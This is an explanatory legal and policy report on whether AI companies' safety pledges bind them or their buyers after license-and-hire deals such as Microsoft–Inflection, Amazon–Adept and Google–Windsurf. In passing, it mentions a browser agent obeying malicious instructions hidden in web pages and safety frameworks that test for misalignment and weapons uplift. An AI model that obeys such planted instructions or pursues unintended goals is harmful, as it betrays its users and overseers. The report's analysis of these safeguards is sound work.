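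The warnings became stronger in March. Companies that fail to file for high-value mass hires could break both the Hart-Scott-Rodino and Clayton Acts, Kowarski (2026) reported in *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*. A week later, the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements, according to Koenig (2026) in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*.

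On 25 March, the two agencies also asked the public whether to change the notification rules. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes an increase in unreported deals that leave a company intact "but not competitively viable". The agencies were considering changes that would cover reverse acquihires and some non-exclusive licenses. With those changes, a company could no longer count on the word "non-exclusive" to keep a deal like Inflection's outside the rules.

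The technology trade group CCIA (2026) acknowledged a need for regulatory clarity but argued that the agencies should first identify problems that their existing powers cannot solve. It also wanted evidence that earlier expansions of the notification form had improved enforcement.

A federal court in Texas struck down the FTC's expanded notification form in February 2026, a year after it came into use. DLA Piper (2026) reported that the FTC had asked to pause its appeal while it considered new rules, and aimed to publish any proposal by the end of the year. None appears to have been published by early December. In *The HSR rollercoaster*, A&O Shearman expects the FTC to have to decide by January 2027 whether to continue the appeal, and thinks the old form could remain in use until 2028. Even a new form would not be enough, since it only changes what companies disclose once they have to file.

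Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the agency had become better at discovering these deals before they closed, which matters because completed deals are hard to undo. The agency was still studying whether its existing tools were enough. Ferguson also told companies to stop looking for "clever ways to get around the antitrust laws" and promised not to hold up lawful deals. By late 2026, US officials were openly hostile to the structure Microsoft had used but had not yet changed the rules that made it attractive.

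### Could a merger review have protected the safety promises?

There is no public sign that any of these authorities considered Inflection's White House commitments. The CMA cleared the deal without conditions, and neither the Commission nor the German office reached a stage where it could have imposed any. The Dutch authority's published concerns were about innovation and choice.

Merger law gives regulators little power to impose a general safety obligation. The UK's CMA can accept binding promises from companies instead of opening an in-depth inquiry, but only to address a competition problem it has identified. It found none here, so it could not have required Microsoft to adopt Inflection's October 2023 policy. UK ministers can intervene in mergers on a few other grounds, such as media plurality and financial stability, and a separate law covers national security. AI safety in general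 is not one of those grounds, though ministers can ask Parliament to approve new ones.

Competition authorities also protect quality, which can include safety. If two companies competed to offer the safer chatbot and a merger would end that competition, a regulator could in principle demand a remedy that preserved it. Inflection would have been a poor test of this, because the CMA found no important way in which Pi put pressure on its rivals.

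The CMA established its power to review the deal by finding that a business had moved to Microsoft. That finding does not mean that Inflection's safety commitments moved too, because whether a buyer inherits obligations is a separate question of successor liability.

US regulators seem unlikely to use merger reviews to enforce safety promises. In September 2026, FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies asking for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The FTC's request for comment covers foreign investors, defence contracts and family homes, but has no question about safety commitments.

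A duty to notify could still give the government warning before a team leaves. But US law keeps merger filings confidential, and the FTC was considering asking companies for voluntary waivers even to share information with the Department of War. The officials responsible for a safety commitment might therefore learn of a deal only when the companies announced it.

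## Could anyone enforce the promises against Inflection or Microsoft?

Probably nobody could have forced Inflection to carry out its White House commitments, and Microsoft almost certainly did not inherit them. Contract law offers little help because there is no sign that anyone gave Inflection anything in return for its promises. The most realistic route is the FTC's power to act against deceptive statements, but the agency would more likely stop Inflection from advertising a promise than make it test its models. There is no public sign that anyone has tried any of these routes against either company.

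### Contract

In US law, a promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives or promises something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. The terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them. These rules come from state law but vary little between states.

The White House text lists what the companies will do but nothing that the government will do in return. Inflection's leaders got a public appearance at the White House, but that counts as something given in return only if the two sides bargained for it. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, thought it fair to assume that the administration had offered concessions to some companies and might have threatened those that refused. Proof of a concession would be strong evidence of the missing exchange, but they were guessing. Proof of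 a threat could help Inflection, because a party can sometimes escape a contract it made under improper pressure.

The wording also suggests that nobody meant to make a contract. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", which implies that the commitments themselves were not binding. The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect, and courts distinguish a statement of intention from a promise.

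A plaintiff would also struggle to find a promise that was both definite and applicable. The promises clear enough for a court to apply, such as reporting safety test results for each significant new model, covered only models beyond the industry frontier, so they probably never applied. Those without that limit, such as "advancing privacy", did apply but are too vague to measure.

Inflection's October 2023 policy does not have the scope problem, but it was not part of an exchange either. The UK government asked companies to describe their practices, and Inflection did so. The Seoul commitments also lack an exchange.

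Even if there were a contract, the government would be the obvious party to enforce it. US courts generally treat members of the public as incidental beneficiaries of government contracts, who cannot sue unless the contract shows that the parties meant to give them that right. A business that licensed Inflection 3.0 would have a much stronger claim if its own contract promised safety documentation, but no such contract is public.

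### Did anyone rely on the promises?

Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises for which nobody gave anything in return. The plaintiff must show a clear promise that the promisor should have expected people to act on. Someone must also have reasonably acted on it and been harmed as a result, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. Courts can limit the award to what the plaintiff lost by relying on the promise.

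It is hard to find anyone who relied on the promises and suffered a loss as a result. Inflection's large investors could not have relied on the White House commitments when they funded the company, because Inflection announced the $1.3 billion round three weeks before it made them. Pi's users may have trusted the company more because of its promises, but the service was free, so a user would struggle to show a financial loss. A business that bought Inflection 3.0 could have expected safety documents, but if none came, it would have known before it had relied on the model for long.

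If the government argued that it held back from regulating because the companies had volunteered, the record would count against it. On the day of the announcement, the administration was already developing an executive order and said it would pursue legislation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*.

A much stronger claim based on a company's public statements has failed this test. Ypsilanti Township in Michigan gave General Motors tax breaks for its Willow Run plant, and the company then decided to move production to Texas. A trial judge ordered GM to keep the work there, but a state appeals court reversed the order in 1993. It held that GM's statements about keeping jobs in the township were typical of businesses seeking tax breaks and did not amount to a promise. The township had given up tax revenue,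 and no one is known to have made a comparable sacrifice in reliance on Inflection's commitments.

### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way, meaning a way likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a paper on AI products that do not work as advertised, says the FTC need not show that the company intended to deceive or that anyone was actually deceived. The FTC also doesn't need to show that anyone gave Inflection something in exchange for its promises. The agency can therefore avoid the main obstacles to contract and estoppel claims.

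Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* makes the fullest argument for using Section 5 against the signatories. Senior people from each company publicly affirmed the principles at the White House, and several companies repeated them on their websites. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the US-EU Safe Harbor, a voluntary program for transferring personal data. It has also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own rules. The law firm sees no reason to treat a voluntary AI pledge differently.

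Safe Harbor is an imperfect comparison because claims to be in that program were easier to verify than a promise to "prioritize research on societal risks". The FTC could often check a list to see whether a company had a current certification, but no such list exists for the research promise. Kelley Drye concedes that many of the AI principles are vague or concern future actions, but argues that some were immediately actionable, including the promises on testing and on reporting a system's limitations.

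Those two promises cover only models beyond the frontier. That limit might protect Inflection less under Section 5 than in a contract case, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer. In its July 2023 blog post, Inflection promised to "red-team everything" and gave the threshold only in a linked document. Under the FTC's proposed July 2026 statement on AI accuracy, a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough if the overall impression stays the same, according to Arnold & Porter. If the agency applied the same reasoning to safety claims, it might find that a user of Pi could reasonably have thought the promise covered Pi.

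The FTC would then have to prove that a particular statement was misleading. The unfulfilled promise of a technical safety paper is a poor candidate, because a late paper isn't deceptive if the company meant to write it. The October 2023 policy's promise of safety documentation is a better one, since there is no public evidence of any for Inflection 3.0.

Statements from after the Microsoft deal may be the best targets, since the remaining company made them. In November 2024 Inflection told FedScoop that its commitments remained. Two months later it told the Brennan Center about its encrypted weights, background checks and independent audits. These are claims of fact, and the FTC could demand the records behind them. If there were no audits, the FTC could show that the claim was false without settling what "frontier" means. But Inflection made these claims to a reporter and to researchers,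 so the FTC would still have to explain how they were likely to influence customers.

Lack of public evidence would not be enough to win such a case, because the company may have done the work privately.

The available penalty is also mild. According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek an injunction, and it often settles cases through long-term consent orders that allow monitoring and fines for later violations. An order against Inflection would probably prohibit false claims about safety. The company could comply by testing its models as promised or by withdrawing the promise.

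### Would the current FTC bring the case?

The FTC's priorities have changed since 2023. President Trump's AI Action Plan told the agency to review earlier investigations and orders for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing service whose customers could use it to generate fake reviews. The agency concluded that the possibility of misuse did not make the tool unlawful.

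The FTC has continued to act against false claims about AI products. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, calls this a "dual approach" and describes several cases. Workado, for example, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text and said it was developed on a broad range of material. According to the FTC, the company had trained or fine-tuned the tool's model mainly to classify academic writing. Another case, against Air AI, involved claims made to entrepreneurs and small businesses, so selling to businesses would not necessarily protect Inflection.

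A false claim about audits or testing would fit this pattern, but a case over too little red-teaming would not, because the agency would have to judge how much safety work was enough. In the cases DiResta describes, customers had also often paid for something that didn't work as advertised or lost money on false promises of income. Inflection is small and has a modest share of the chatbot market, and there is no public sign of similar losses.

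State attorneys general have almost the same power under their own consumer protection laws. California once let private citizens bring such cases even if they had lost nothing. Marc Kasky, an activist, used that rule to sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002, the California Supreme Court held that the statements could count as commercial speech, which the state may regulate if it is misleading. Nike settled for $1.5 million in 2003. The following year, California voters limited private suits under the state's main consumer protection law to people who had lost money or property. A user of the free version of Pi would have trouble showing such a loss.

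### What legal commentators expected

In 2023, commentators on both sides of the policy debate saw the FTC as the likely enforcer. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* welcomed the possibility and argued that voluntary commitments might be the strongest step available in the United States. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner objected, citing a *Washington Post* report in which an unnamed FTC official said that departing from the commitments might count as deceptive. They saw this as evidence that the promises weren't really voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the text had no enforcement mechanism, but that breaking a public promise could expose a company to enforcement under Section 5.

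*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is less hopeful. It finds that voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories have the weakest institutional design of the arrangements it compares, partly because companies can revise them unilaterally. Deception law can punish a company for leaving a false promise in place, but generally not for openly dropping a promise about future models.

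These analyses mostly assume that the company that made a promise can still keep it. None of them covers a signatory whose staff have moved to another company.

### The duties of Inflection's directors

Because Inflection was a public benefit corporation, its directors had a duty to balance shareholders' interests against wider ones. Delaware law probably applies, since "public benefit corporation" is Delaware's name for this kind of business and most venture-backed start-ups incorporate there.

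In March 2024, that duty required Inflection's board to weigh the price along with what losing the staff would mean for Pi's users and for the stated purpose of developing AI that improves human well-being. The board did not have to reject the deal or keep the White House commitments, because nothing public suggests the charter mentioned them. It could also have argued that Microsoft would put the team's work in front of far more people.

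Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. A plaintiff could argue that Reid Hoffman and Suleyman were not disinterested, because Hoffman sat on both companies' boards and Suleyman was about to join Microsoft. The outcome might then depend on whether they took part in the vote, which neither company has disclosed.

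Very few people could bring this case. In a private Delaware company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The statute expressly rules out any duty to outsiders based on their interest in the public benefit, so Pi's users have no claim. Inflection's larger investors probably met the 2% threshold when they agreed to the deal, but they reportedly got back more than they invested. They also gave up their claims against Microsoft over the hiring, though it is unclear whether they released Inflection's directors.

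Delaware requires the company to report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the company doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Inflection could therefore have given its investors a full account of its safety work without publishing any of it.

Delaware courts also usually apply a three-year limit to claims against directors, so a suit over the March 2024 deal would normally have to begin by March 2027. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, arguing that it had violated its original nonprofit structure, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the case leaves open how far an AI company's founding promises bind it.

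### Did Microsoft inherit Inflection's obligations?

If Microsoft had merged with Inflection, it would have taken on Inflection's obligations automatically. If it had bought all the shares, Inflection would have kept those obligations as Microsoft's subsidiary. Under the law of successor liability, a company that buys another's assets generally does not take on the seller's obligations, though state courts recognise four main exceptions.

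| Exception | What courts usually look for | Inflection and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The buyer agreed, in words or by its conduct, to take on the obligation | No public evidence, but parts of the agreements are secret |
| De facto merger | The seller's owners become owners of the buyer; the seller closes; the buyer pays the debts needed to keep the business going; staff, managers, assets and operations carry on | Most staff and the top managers moved; Pi and ownership of the technology did not; Inflection stayed open |
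| Mere continuation | The buyer is really the seller in a new form, with the same owners or directors, and has often paid too little | Microsoft was already a huge separate company and reportedly paid about $650 million |
| Fraud | The parties made the deal to escape the seller's obligations | No public evidence of that purpose |

A plaintiff would have two problems before reaching any of these exceptions. First, successor liability passes on a legal obligation, so if the White House commitments never bound Inflection in law, Microsoft had nothing to inherit. Second, Microsoft hired people, whom no company owns, and received a non-exclusive license, so it didn't buy Inflection's assets in the usual sense.

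The exception for assumed obligations is the only one that unpublished documents could easily change. The license, for example, might contain conditions on how Microsoft may use Inflection's models. Such conditions would bind Microsoft by contract, but Inflection would normally be the party entitled to enforce them. Microsoft's own White House commitments don't help much, because they covered Microsoft's models and came eight months before the deal.

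The strongest evidence for a de facto merger is the movement of staff. Nearly the whole team moved together and continued part of its earlier work, which was enough for the CMA to treat the deal as a merger. Successor liability usually requires more, and many courts give special weight to whether the seller's owners became owners of the buyer. In *Cargo Partner v. Albatrans* (2003), a federal appeals court applying New York law refused to make a buyer pay the seller's unpaid bills because the seller's owners had not become owners of the buyer. Inflection's investors reportedly received cash. Suleyman received Microsoft stock, but as far as public reports show, it was pay for his new job.

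Mere continuation looks hard to prove in California, though some of the facts support it. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), the state's Supreme Court said that earlier cases had found a continuation where the buyer paid too little to satisfy the seller's creditors, or where the two companies shared officers, directors or shareholders. Hoffman was a director of both companies, and Microsoft was an investor in Inflection. But a California appeals court held in *Franklin v. USX* (2001) that inadequate payment is essential. Microsoft's reported payments covered a full return to investors, or a large part of it, and nobody has suggested that ordinary creditors went unpaid. Microsoft was also founded in 1975 and Inflection in 2022, so it would be odd to call Microsoft a continuation of the start-up.

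Proving fraud would require evidence that the companies wanted to escape Inflection's obligations. The FTC reportedly investigated whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid merger review, but that is a different purpose. Ignoring the White House commitments carried no penalty and few other consequences, so avoiding them would have been an unlikely reason to spend $650 million.

These rules exist mainly to protect creditors from a seller that gives away its property and leaves them with an empty company. A seller that keeps its owners and assets and receives a fair payment can still pay what it owes, so courts see little reason to pursue the buyer. That reasoning makes sense for an unpaid bill but works badly for a promise to test AI models, which depends more on skilled people than on money or legal title. Inflection kept almost everything that courts look for, even though it lost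 most of the people it needed to do that testing.

The movement of staff matters more in labour law. If a new employer continues a business and hires most of its staff from the previous employer, it may have to bargain with their union. But in *NLRB v. Burns* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that such an employer is not automatically bound by its predecessor's union contract. Hiring another company's staff can therefore create a legal duty without binding the new employer to that company's promises.

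*Ray v. Alad* created a further exception in California for people injured by defective products. It applies to a buyer that continues the seller's product line, but Microsoft did not take over Pi. The lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots raise separate questions about whether a company that hires another's staff is responsible for injuries.

### Promises that followed customers' data

In one area, personal data, US authorities have insisted that a company's promises should survive a deal. Since 2000 the FTC has taken the position that a buyer of such data must keep the seller's promises to the people who supplied it.

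Toysmart, an online toy shop, had told customers that their information would "never be shared with a third party". In May 2000 it announced that it was closing, then offered its customer list for sale, including children's names and birthdates. TRUSTe, which had licensed its privacy seal to the shop, alerted the FTC, and the FTC sued in July.

The settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the list only together with its whole website, and only to a company in a related market. The buyer had to agree expressly to be Toysmart's "successor-in-interest" for the data. It also had to get customers' consent before using the existing information in new ways. If no suitable buyer appeared within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the list.

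The FTC used its power over Toysmart to limit the sale to buyers that agreed to take on the privacy policy. It did not claim that every buyer would inherit the policy automatically. This fits the exception in successor liability for buyers that agree to assume the seller's obligations. Two of the five commissioners thought even this was too lenient. One, Orson Swindle, wrote that "never" really means never. According to InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*, state attorneys general also thought that such a sale would break the promise.

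No buyer ever tested the terms. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001) describes how a Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart agreed to pay creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The case therefore produced an influential settlement but no ruling on what a buyer owes.

When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, WhatsApp had promised not to use its customers' data for advertising. Jessica Rich, the head of consumer protection at the FTC, wrote to both companies that the purchase "would not nullify these promises", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Acquisitions Don't Nullify Prior Privacy Promises* (2014) reported. The FTC added that both companies could violate Section 5 if WhatsApp broke its promises, and that they needed users' active consent for any material change in how they used data already collected.

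That case had two features that Inflection's lacks. Facebook itself had told consumers that WhatsApp's privacy practices would continue, so the FTC could hold it to that statement. Facebook was also under an FTC order from 2011, and each violation could cost it $16,000.

The letter did not settle what would happen when the buyer changed the policy. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share user data with Facebook unless users opted out. Two privacy groups, EPIC and CDD (2016), complained to the FTC that this broke the earlier promise. A related letter from CDD (Center for Digital Democracy, 2016) cited the 2004 *Gateway Learning* case, in which the FTC treated applying a changed privacy policy to data already collected as unfair. The FTC apparently never brought a public case over the complaint. The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017, but for giving misleading information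 during the merger review.

The genetic testing company 23andMe made the promise more explicit. Its privacy statement said that if the company sold personal information in a bankruptcy or merger, the statement would still apply to the data "as transferred to the new entity". After 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, the FTC's chairman wrote to the officials overseeing the case that any buyer should expressly agree to follow that policy (Ferguson, 2025). A nonprofit led by co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought the business that July for $305 million and agreed to keep its privacy policies.

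Ferguson could also point to the Bankruptcy Code, which restricts sales of personal data that conflict with a company's privacy policy. Congress added that restriction in 2005, after Toysmart, so the protection no longer depended only on the FTC's view of deception.

### Why a safety pledge is harder to attach to a deal

A promise about personal data still applies when the data is sold, because customers relied on that promise when they supplied the data. Mozelle Thompson, a commissioner who voted for the Toysmart settlement, called the obligation "the very basis for the existence of the asset". Ferguson similarly wrote that 23andMe's users had relied on the company's statements. Those customers are an identifiable group, and they gave up something that the buyer now wants.

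Inflection trained its models with investors' money and computing power it rented or bought, and it would have owned them whether or not it had made promises at the White House. Nobody gave it the models in return for a promise to test them, so a buyer doesn't hold anything that the public handed over on conditions.

A privacy promise is also easier for a new owner to keep than a promise of red-teaming. The owner can usually comply by leaving the data alone or deleting it. Red-teaming requires it to employ testers, decide what counts as a failure and repeat the work for each new model. A court or agency would find it much harder to write and supervise an order requiring all that.

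The comparison is weaker still because the Microsoft deal left Pi's users and their data with Inflection, which told users that its privacy policies were unchanged. The FTC's precedents would therefore support holding Inflection to its privacy promises, but they give the agency little reason to hold Microsoft to Inflection's safety promises.

The comparison would be closer if Microsoft had sold access to Inflection-2.5 and repeated Inflection's claims about its testing. Microsoft would then have made those claims itself, and Section 5 could apply whether or not Microsoft was Inflection's successor. There is no public evidence that Microsoft did this.

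### Microsoft's own promises

Holding Microsoft to its own promises would be simpler than holding it to Inflection's. The FTC could ask whether Microsoft's 2023 promise of outside tests for dangerous capabilities misled customers of MAI-Thinking-1. But Microsoft disclosed in the model's technical report that structured evaluations of this kind were out of scope, which is a fairly good defence against a claim of deception.

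California has gone further by giving some published safety policies legal force. Under Senate Bill 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it almost certainly doesn't cover Inflection. It would cover Microsoft only if the company trained a model above that threshold, and MAI-Base-2 appears to be well below it.

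The White House returned to voluntary promises in September 2026 with a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that it focuses on internal controls and independent audits. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the one-page text states no consequences for a company that ignores it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Neither Microsoft nor Inflection was among the six original signatories.

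## What happened to safety promises in the Adept, Windsurf and other similar deals?

Most of the start-ups in similar deals had made no formal safety promises. Adept, Covariant, Windsurf and Groq never signed the White House commitments, and the people hired away from them joined companies that had. Scale AI did sign, but it kept most of its staff when Meta hired its chief executive. Inflection is the only signatory known to have lost almost all its staff in a license-and-hire deal. Most of Windsurf's staff, however, went to Cognition along with the ownership of its coding models, and Cognition has apparently never published a safety framework.

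### Adept and Amazon, June 2024

Adept was a San Francisco start-up that built AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. It sold them to businesses to automate routine work such as processing applications. On 28 June 2024, three months after Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024).

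Rohit Prasad, who ran Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), announced the hires in an internal memo that GeekWire published. Amazon also took a non-exclusive license to Adept's agent technology, its models that handle images and text, and a few datasets.

Adept had around 100 employees, judging by LinkedIn, and Amazon said about 20 would stay. Five weeks later, Albergotti (2024) reported in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* that about a third of employees remained. By either figure, Adept lost most of its staff, as Inflection had.

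Albergotti reported that Adept would receive around $25 million and that its investors would roughly recover their $414 million investment. Nobody has published Amazon's total payment. Adept's ownership did not change, and Luan oversaw the arrangement that repaid the investors with Amazon's money.

Amazon said it did not consider the deal an acquisition because it wasn't interested in owning Adept's business and technology. That is hard to reconcile with Prasad's memo, in which he told staff that the license would speed up Amazon's plans for agents. Albergotti thought it plausible that Amazon wanted only the people, and that the payments let the founders leave without abandoning investors they might need for their next company.

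What remained of Adept made its head of engineering, Zach Brock, chief executive and gave up trying to build general intelligence. Adept said that continuing would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for its models. It would now focus on agents for business customers, much as Inflection had turned to businesses after its own deal.

Adept had promised very little about safety, so there was almost nothing for anyone to keep or break after the deal. In *ACT-1* (2022), the post that introduced its first large model, the company acknowledged that such systems could cause harm if people misused them or if they did not do what users wanted. It planned to combat misuse with "a combination of machine learning techniques and careful, staged deployment", and to judge its models by how well they satisfied users' preferences. Adept named no test, deadline or result that would stop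 a release, and it signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments.

### What covered Adept's former staff at Amazon

Amazon had signed both sets of commitments by the time Luan's team arrived, but it did not publish a safety framework until February 2025. The framework applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon". Read literally, that phrase covers what the team later built at Amazon but not the models licensed from Adept, unless Amazon developed those into models of its own.

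Amazon's framework sets a threshold for each of three dangers. A model crosses the first if it could let someone without expertise reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second concerns finding and exploiting valuable new software vulnerabilities, and the third concerns fully automating the development of dangerous frontier models. Amazon promises not to release a model that crosses a threshold until it has added adequate safeguards, and leaves the decision to senior leadership.

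The Seoul commitments asked companies not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Amazon's framework covers only release, and Amazon did not promise to stop developing such a model. METR's comparison of twelve published frameworks lists eight with conditions for halting development, including Microsoft's and Meta's but not Amazon's.

The former Adept team's main product was Nova Act, a model and set of developer tools for agents that work in a web browser. Amazon unveiled it in March 2025 and made it generally available that December. The closest thing to a published safety evaluation of Nova Act is *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026), which reports Amazon's tests of the model on which Nova Act is based.

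An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, ran a red-teaming study with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below the weapons threshold, though it meaningfully improved the planning of radiological attacks. Amazon responded by adding more filters and monitoring. On CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the model solved 10% unaided and 15% with guidance. METR reviewed the work on automated AI research.

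But Nova Act runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite, and Krishna and colleagues describe their results only as "also indicative" of that version. Further training for browser tasks could have changed how the model behaves. A browser agent is also more likely to buy the wrong thing or obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page than to create one of the framework's three dangers. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tells customers in its Nova Act service card to evaluate the agent's reliability on their own workflows.

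Even with these gaps, the team's work received far more documented safety testing at Amazon than Adept had ever published.

### Windsurf, Google and Cognition, July 2025

Windsurf, formerly called Codeium, made a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. According to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, OpenAI had agreed by early May 2025 to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, but the purchase fell through, partly because Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology.

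OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate then expired, and on 11 July Google announced its own deal. Fortune (2025) reported that Windsurf's chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and some of their colleagues joined Google DeepMind to work on coding agents. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) put the price at about $2.4 billion. Google took no stake in Windsurf.

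Google's payment covered license fees and pay for the new employees, and the license was non-exclusive, according to ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal*. Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition* puts the number of staff who moved with the two founders at roughly 40. Zeff (2025) reported in *Cognition, maker of the AI coding agent Devin, acquires Windsurf* that Windsurf had a team of 250. Google therefore took the leaders and researchers but left behind a working business with more than 80% of its staff.

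Windsurf had $82 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 350 business customers, according to Cognition figures reported by Verdict. Windsurf's head of business, Jeff Wang, became interim chief executive, and the company remained independent for one weekend.

On 14 July Cognition, a start-up known for its coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying what was left of Windsurf. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised Cognition, said the purchase included Windsurf's intellectual property, product, trademark, brand, business and people. VentureBeat reported that the companies did not disclose the price. All of Windsurf's employees received equity.

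Windsurf had not signed the White House or Seoul commitments. If it had, successor liability law would have been awkward to apply, because the two deals split the company. Cognition bought the business and would have been much more likely than Google to take on any binding obligations, but the people who had led Windsurf's research were at Google.

Those who went to Google were in much the same position as Adept's former staff at Amazon, except that Google's safety framework was already in force when they arrived. Google had signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and Wang and colleagues gave it 76.7%, the third-highest score of the 16 signatories. METR notes that Google DeepMind's framework sets capability levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The level for machine learning research is especially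 relevant to a team that builds coding agents, since writing code is a large part of that research.

In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a coding editor that the former Windsurf team had worked on. It launched with Gemini 3 Pro, and Google published a report on its tests of that model under the framework. Here too, hired staff ended up building on a model that had gone through a more formal process than their start-up had in place.

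### Did any safety policy cover Windsurf's own models?

There were apparently no safety promises, either before the two deals or after them. Windsurf released its own models, the SWE-1 family, in May 2025, two months before it was split up. The announcement, *SWE-1: Our First Frontier Models*, is now on Cognition's website. Windsurf said SWE-1 was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in reasoning about which tools to use and came close to all the frontier models, but admitted that it was "not the absolute frontier".

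Windsurf tested how well SWE-1 finished half-done programming tasks and how well it completed whole tasks on its own. It also ran a blind experiment on its customers to see how much of the model's code they kept. It reported no tests of whether the model would help write malware or damage a user's system, and mentioned no safety policy. These omissions matter more than they would for a chatbot because Windsurf was building models to work in the terminal, where they can run commands on a user's computer.

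Cognition kept developing the SWE family and released SWE-1.5 in October 2025, describing it as a "frontier-size model" with hundreds of billions of parameters. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Willison (2025) observed that the company seemed unwilling to share details of the base model. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether another developer had already tested that model for dangerous capabilities.

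METR's list of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks, dated two months later, includes neither Windsurf nor Cognition. Cognition does not appear to have published a framework since.

Meanwhile, Cognition's models have become more important. Its *More Devins in More Places* reports that SWE-1.6 became the most used model in Windsurf. The successors to SWE-1.6 are built on models from Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory that was not on METR's list either. LLM Reference's *SWE-1 Models by Cognition* traces SWE-1.7, from July 2026, to Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code. LLM Reference (2026) reports that SWE-2, which Cognition launched on 10 September, is based on the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 and was trained further with extensive reinforcement learning. Because of that further training, any safety tests Moonshot may have run on Kimi K3 are a less reliable guide to SWE-2.

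California's Senate Bill 53 could eventually require a framework from Cognition. The law requires one only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and only if a model's training, including any later training, exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The Decoder reported that Cognition reached $492 million in annualised revenue in 2026 after very rapid growth. Its actual 2025 revenue was therefore almost certainly well below the limit, though its 2026 revenue may not be. Whether any SWE model exceeds the computing threshold is unknown.

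The Windsurf name has also been falling out of use. According to New Market Pitch's *How's Cognition doing these days?*, Cognition had turned the editor into a product called Devin Desktop by June 2026. If Windsurf had made a public promise about "Windsurf's models", it would now be hard to say which products the promise covered.

### Scale AI and Meta, June 2025

Scale AI is the closest comparison to Inflection because it had also signed the White House commitments, in September 2023. Its main business was supplying labelled training data and testing other companies' AI models. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, reportedly without voting rights, and hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its work on superintelligence. A few other Scale employees also moved to Meta.

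Meta's deal with Scale differed from the usual license-and-hire deal. Meta bought shares in Scale, while Microsoft, already an investor in Inflection, bought none in March 2024. Meta and Scale agreed to expand their existing data business rather than centre the deal on a technology license. Alexandr Wang also kept a seat on Scale's board, and Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

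Scale lost some work from customers that competed with Meta, and in July it cut about 200 jobs, 14% of its workforce, leaving roughly 1,200 employees. In the deal, Scale lost its leader and some of its independence from one large customer, but it still had enough staff to keep a promise.

Scale's promise was also harder to escape than Inflection's. Inflection could fall outside most of the commitments by no longer building frontier models, but Scale would have to stop improving its own models, because the September 2023 text compares a new model with the company's own best.

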